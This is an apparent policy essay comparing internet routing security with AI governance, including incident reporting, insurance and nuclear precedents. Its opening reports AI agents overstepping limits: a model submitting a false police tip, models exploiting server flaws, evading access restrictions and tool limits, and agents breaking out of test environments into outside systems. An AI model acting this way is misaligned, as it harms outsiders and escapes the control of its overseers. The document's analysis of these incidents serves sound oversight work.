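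On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description.

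A spam filter caught the tip, so no detective followed it up. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it. Like Birch, the police had received an unverified claim from an unknown sender. They could have learned from a signed request that an AI company's software had sent the form, but only if Anthropic had signed it and the website had checked the signature.

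The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says it notified each agency and calls the real-world impact minimal. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement because Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request. It has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring.

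Other incidents that year were more serious. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during similar tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had enabled internet access on purpose. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

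These cases come from developers' work and government tests, some with safeguards switched off, so they do not show how often deployed agents harm outsiders. Such harm is also easy to miss. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its hacking tests and found three break-ins. It did not find a fourth, from January, until August, in records that search had missed. It then scanned some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Few deployers could afford a search on that scale, and the people harmed are often not their customers.

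### Sharing reports of incidents

Companies could learn from one another's incidents if they heard about them. On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, wrote the draft. SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish recommendations and tests where appropriate.

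According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report when an AI system enters an outside system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also keep detailed records of what the agent did. A mistaken belief that the target was a simulation would not excuse a member from reporting, which fits the four Claude break-ins exactly. The draft sets these deadlines:

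- **As soon as possible:** notify the affected organisations.
- **Four business days:** send SAFE a confidential first report.
- **30 days:** publish a preliminary account, when appropriate.
- **90 days:** report on repairs.

Cybersecurity Dive adds a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

The false murder tip might not count under these rules, because anyone may fill in a public form. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, but the tip would count under its broader working definition, which covers any event that caused harm or could have. Deadlines would also do little to shorten the two-month delay if they began only when a company noticed what its agent had done.

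#### The aviation model and its missing parts

SAFE takes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as its model. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using that system. He had briefly entered airspace that the controller had told him to avoid, because another radio call drowned out part of the instruction. He reported the error because NASA would protect his identity and had no power to punish him, and because prompt reporting gave him limited immunity from the aviation regulator.

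SAFE offers no such immunity. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the same records that a company keeps for the exchange. A company that reports therefore takes on the legal risk while others get most of the benefit, which is a collective-action problem. Before any company had to file a report, an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share.

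Accascina also objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest. Governments would take part only as observers. Techzine reports that in September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation and Nvidia stepped back, so that no single company would steer it. This makes SAFE less dependent on one vendor but does not put a public institution in charge. SAFE was still a proposal at that point, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

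He also worries that the lessons could stay within the alliance. He wants individual reports to remain confidential and the lessons to be public by default, because people outside the alliance also build and run AI systems. Public lessons would do more good, but they would also weaken the incentive to join, since a company could read them without reporting anything. Aviation avoids this problem by rewarding those who report.

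Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's essay, doubted that lawmakers would grant AI companies immunity after a summer in which agents had escaped. He added that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray without a report from the pilot, whereas the public learns of most AI incidents only when a company chooses to disclose them. Hugging Face detected and contained the OpenAI intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed it five days later. Accascina accepted the point but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which does not yet exist.

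## Which routing lessons carry over to AI

The lessons of routing apply better to the companies that deploy AI agents than to those that train the most capable models. The table compares both groups with networks on seven conditions that affect whether a safety practice can spread without an enforcer.

| Condition | Internet routing | Frontier developers | Deployers of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nearly 88,000 networks | About five | Many thousands |
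| Concentration | A few tens of carriers connect the rest | Very high, except for published weights | Low, but most rely on a few models, clouds and protocols |
| Can outsiders measure conduct? | Signing fully, enforcing partly | Released models yes, training hardly | Signed requests yes, internal limits on agents no |
| Does a lone adopter gain? | Some from filtering and signing, none from BGPsec | Yes from better security, no from a pause | Yes from access limits, little from signing requests |
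| Can anyone undo the harm? | Usually within hours, but not thefts or infections | A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights | Some orders and payments, but not leaks or break-ins |
| Speed of change | BGP dates from 1989 | New models every few months | New models, plus protocols that change within months |
| Is there an agreed practice? | Yes: filtering, signing, enforcing | Partly, with no agreement on when to stop | Partly, with no robust fix for prompt injection |

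### Five developers and thousands of deployers

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. It argues that these are few enough for a government to assess itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could. No government could inspect 88,000 networks that way. Because an enforcer is most practical for frontier developers, they have the least need for routing's lessons about working without one.

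With so few developers, each holdout also matters more. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2 percent chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. If four of them cut their own chance to 0.2 percent, the combined chance falls to 2.8 percent, and most of that comes from the fifth. Partial adoption helps a great deal here, much as it does when only some carriers reject false routes. But it may barely reduce misuse, because a criminal who needs only one unprotected model can use the fifth developer's.

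Even when developers mean well, the more of them decide independently whether a system is safe to release, the more likely it is that one will wrongly decide that it is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this idea, called the unilateralist's curse, to AI.

The number of deployers is closer to the number of networks, and it is growing much faster. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares the internet's protocols with those for agents, and cites a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, about 15 months after the protocol's release. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of computers.

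A few companies have great influence over these deployers. Eight companies appoint all but one member of the governing board of the foundation that now houses MCP. If they changed the protocol's defaults, tens of thousands of servers might follow, so they could spread a safeguard quickly, or block one. Bucknall and colleagues warn that MCP's leaders might reject security measures that hurt their employers, and that the community has no way to remove them. At the IETF, by contrast, a committee of ten randomly chosen participants appoints many of the leaders.

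### Harm, speed and disagreement

Most routing incidents ended within hours, so operators could learn from them slowly. AI developers may not be able to. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that harms may become more severe while the time to respond gets shorter, which would make learning from accidents undesirable or impossible. This is probably the most important difference in the table for frontier developers.

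Security practices have changed faster for MCP than for routing. A prefix filter of the kind that providers adopted in the late 1990s would still stop most hijacks. MCP gained optional authorization in March 2025 and adopted a different way of registering clients that November, because many server developers had struggled with the first method, which it kept as a fallback for older software. In a study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, 96.6 percent of the tested servers with authorization had a flaw in how they used that first method. Within about a year of the protocol's release, deployers therefore had insecure legacy software to support.

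But a developer can also update a model and make every agent that runs on it harder to trick, which nobody could do for all the world's routers.

Network operators agree on what a hijack is because a registry records who holds each address prefix. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the standard for an airworthy plane. For some weaknesses in AI agents, engineers have no robust remedy, so there is no finished practice to spread.

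### Making the practice cheap for small actors

Most networks that sign their routes let a registry's website handle the difficult part. Web encryption spread in a similar way. It had a standard by 2000, but half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default in 2017. Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes for its eventual success: Let's Encrypt offered free certificates that were easy to install, browsers warned users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on federal websites.

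The closest AI equivalent is a token that limits what an agent may do on a firm's system. Judging by the 96.6 percent figure, a small wholesaler should not have to design its own authorization. The makers of the official MCP software kits could include a working version and switch it on by default. Bucknall and colleagues also propose free, automatic scanning of MCP servers and a warning when an agent connects to an unverified one. Someone would have to fund and maintain these services.

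Checks that are easy to run can also be shallow. The Softaculous hijacker, for example, passed Let's Encrypt's automatic check. An unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark behaved properly for 15 versions, so a single scan at the start would have found nothing wrong. Its maker then added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server.

Cheap tools would do much less to spread tests for dangerous abilities in frontier models, because only a few companies need these tests and they can afford them. Each new model may also require new work by experts.

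### Recruiting the companies on which many depend

When a large carrier rejects false routes, it protects customers who have done nothing themselves. Cloud providers could have similar influence over AI. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic recruited more than 50 organisations to test its Mythos model before public release. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* proposes turning the project into an independent body for the whole industry. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft required any developer using their clouds to join, a company that refused would lose its main ways of reaching customers. Underwriters Laboratories, a private certifier of product safety, gained similar power because building codes, insurers and retailers relied on its approval.

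This would require the cloud provider to see whether its customers comply, and somebody independent to write the rules. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have their own AI businesses, and the essay warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel. Rivals may also refuse to join a program that a competitor leads. OpenAI answered Glasswing with its own security program and criticised arbitrary decisions about who gets access.

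A requirement to identify agents and keep records of their actions fits this approach well. A cloud provider already knows which customer pays for an agent running on its machines, and it could require such records as a condition of service.

The routing comparison does not fit published model weights, because people can run them without a cloud provider. Mark Datysgeld, in a comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, points out that existing open models can do many legal and illegal tasks on a consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory. He adds that governments can still influence chip supply and large platforms, but that this mainly determines who can operate at scale.

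Governments can also promote safety practices through their own purchasing. Dutch purchasing rules list RPKI among the standards that suppliers must meet unless they can explain why not. According to the Internet Society's *Enterprises, Connectivity Providers, and Governments Must Work Together to Increase Routing Security*, this effectively forces vendors to improve. The same list could include authorization for AI agents, since a buyer can test whether a supplier's system accepts a request without a token.

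### Separating proof from refusal

Networks that enforce RPKI still accept unsigned routes, because rejecting them would have cut the first enforcers off from most of the internet. This gradual approach works only if there is a public statement that a false claim can contradict, and if letting unsigned cases through for a while is tolerable.

Signed requests from agents could meet both conditions. Suppose an AI company publicly states that it signs every request from its shopping agent. A website could then block impostors by refusing unsigned requests that claim to come from that agent, while still admitting other visitors, including the many honest agents that do not sign yet. A malicious agent could still get in by claiming no identity, just as a hijacker can announce an unsigned prefix.

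The approach is a poor fit for pre-release safety tests of frontier models, because the untested model may be the most dangerous one. The Institute for Security and Technology analyses a proposed American framework with this weakness. A government body would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release. The developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so an understaffed evaluator would have little effect.

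Who signs a claim also matters. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways to govern AI systems in use, argues that some technical proofs mean little unless a trusted third party verifies them. In routing, the registries fill that role because they allocate the addresses and so already know who holds them. AI has no equivalent body that already knows whether a claim is true.

### Publishing measurements by outsiders

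Publishing measurements may not be enough to change behaviour, since the best trial found at most a modest effect from naming operators. Measurements may help more when someone uses them to make a decision. The Dutch purchasing rule works partly because suppliers can check their own RPKI status on a public website, internet.nl.

Gray Swan's cheating rates for released models suit AI well because other testers with access to a model can run similar tests, and a deployer that dislikes the result can often switch models. The testers need an income that does not depend on pleasing the companies they test. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that verifiers chosen and paid by developers will tend to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis.

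The security of model weights is harder to measure publicly. Outsiders cannot lawfully try to steal the weights without permission, and a detailed report would show thieves the weaknesses. A confidential audit with a published pass-or-fail result would be safer, but the public would have to trust the auditor. Aviation offers a precedent, with regulators requiring independent certification instead of accepting a manufacturer's word (*The Watchtower Imperative*, 2026).

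### Objections to the comparison

Routing security took decades to spread, and AI safety practices may need to spread faster. ROAs took about 13 years to cover half of IPv4 routes, and other internet upgrades have been slower. IPv6, which became a standard in 1998, now reaches about half of users. DNSSEC, which signs the records that translate website names into addresses, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%.

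However, some causes of these delays can be removed. China's signing drive took only about three months once a few large holders acted together. A new default in the software that most deployers use could spread even faster.

Fast growth also makes mistakes permanent sooner. In April 2026 the security company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official kits pass a command from a configuration file to the computer's operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can change the file may be able to run any program. Anthropic replied that MCP relies on the configuration being trustworthy, and that application developers are responsible for safeguards. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of that type from starting until its author published a new file. This is a strong reason to add safeguards early. It also means the objection largely holds for frontier models, which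 change every few months, too quickly for a voluntary practice that takes ten years to spread.

A second difficulty is that routing norms protect a service that everyone wants to work, while some AI norms would require a company to give up an advantage over its rivals. This is true of a pause in training, but less so of protecting weights or stopping agents from breaking into other people's systems, which also serve the company's own interests. Carriers have also risked losing paying customers by rejecting their false routes, but that loss is tiny compared with falling behind in a race to build the most capable AI.

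Scientists have sometimes agreed to give up an advantage. In the 1970s, geneticists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) attributes this success to a small community that shared norms and faced a narrow, technical question. A moratorium on AI proposed in 2023 failed, and even many who signed the proposal ignored it.

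AI developers are also few, but they have far more money at stake and disagree about the danger. Unlike the geneticists, they also risk antitrust action, and Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this threat may deter even beneficial cooperation. A pause therefore probably needs government backing.

The hardest objection is that no registry can confirm that a model is safe, whereas a registry can confirm that the clinic holds its prefix. Developers can partly answer this by making smaller claims, such as a signed statement that a named laboratory ran a particular test on a particular version of a model, along with the result. Others could then check who signed the statement and perhaps repeat the test.

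These smaller claims could become evidence in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends for AI developers. People would still have to judge whether the argument holds, and it would be dangerous to treat a narrow proof as a broad one. The cheating experiments suggest that a model's behaviour can change once it works beside other agents. Similarly, a route with a forged path can match an ROA perfectly.

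### What aviation and nuclear power add

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines aviation and nuclear power and concludes that industry groups were key to improving safety in both. This agrees with the more hopeful evidence from routing. But aviation and nuclear power also have regulators that can ground a plane or close a plant, and the paper addresses its recommendations to national regulators as well as to AI industry groups.

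American nuclear power is the most instructive case. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other", because one owner's mistake could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and gives their operators report cards. Trout describes how several kinds of pressure support it:

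- Owners put pressure on one another to improve.
- An owner must belong to INPO to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses the inspections to set premiums.
- The federal regulator can revoke a licence. INPO once brought about the dismissal of two top executives at a plant owner by passing damaging information to the regulator.

MANRS has only the first of these, and in a weak form. Networks also lack the shared fear that led to INPO, because customers do not abandon the internet when one carrier leaks a route. Frontier developers might well share a reputation, as plant owners do, so the nuclear example probably suits them better than routing does. The Frontier Model Forum is a possible starting point, but Lawfare notes that it lacks mandatory membership, legal authority and government oversight.

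Insurance could also address the externality that has slowed routing security. LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which protects the neighbours too. The owner has little reason to pay for that extra benefit, but a company that insures the whole neighbourhood does. Trout proposes a law requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together. However, Trout works for a company that insures AI, and nuclear plant owners already had liability insurance when Three Mile Island failed. The nuclear solution may also have held back the American industry, which stagnated for decades afterwards even as its safety record improved.

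Nuclear technology changes slowly, so AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends looking instead to fields such as finance, where losses can build up in seconds, and cybersecurity, where defenders face an adversary. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works on nuclear precedents, argues that it is also useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI.

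### When the internet is the wrong model

Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and matches them to possible futures for AI:

| If AI turns out to be | Closest model |
|---|---|
| Dangerous, expensive to build, and dependent on equipment that governments can track | Nuclear technology |
| Low in risk | The internet |
| Dangerous but cheap to build | Genetic engineering, with encryption as a warning |

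The US government's attempt to control encryption is a warning for AI. For decades it tried to restrict software and knowledge that people could easily copy, and it lost the industry's trust in the process. Published model weights would be hard to restrict for the same reason.

On this view, the internet is a poor guide for frontier developers. But Vermeer's internet model mainly describes how engineers and companies built the network while the government paid for early research and stayed out of most decisions. The later struggle to secure routing supports Vermeer's caution, because it shows how long a dangerous gap can last under that kind of governance. The routing evidence also supports Vermeer's point that people need a shared view of the problem before a norm can hold.

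Mengesha starts from an economic problem that routing shares. Preparing for AI emergencies benefits everyone, but the costs fall on whoever prepares, so companies do too little. Uncertainty makes this worse. In climate cooperation experiments that Mengesha cites, contributions collapsed when players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, and nobody knows that threshold for AI either. Routing has less of this problem, because each signed prefix gains some protection even if most others remain unsigned.

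Most routing measures try to prevent incidents, but Mengesha focuses on how to respond when prevention fails. In the proposed *Scenario Response Registry*, AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would file plans for responding to particular events. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. An agreed plan of this kind might have shortened Verizon's long silence during the 2019 route leak.

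The registry could work without everyone joining, because even two companies can coordinate better if they know each other's plans. BGPsec never offered early members that benefit. But a company could file a plan it doesn't intend to carry out. Mengesha suggests that members could post a bond and forfeit it if they fail to act when their own conditions are met. Someone would then need the authority to decide whether the conditions had been met and to keep the money.
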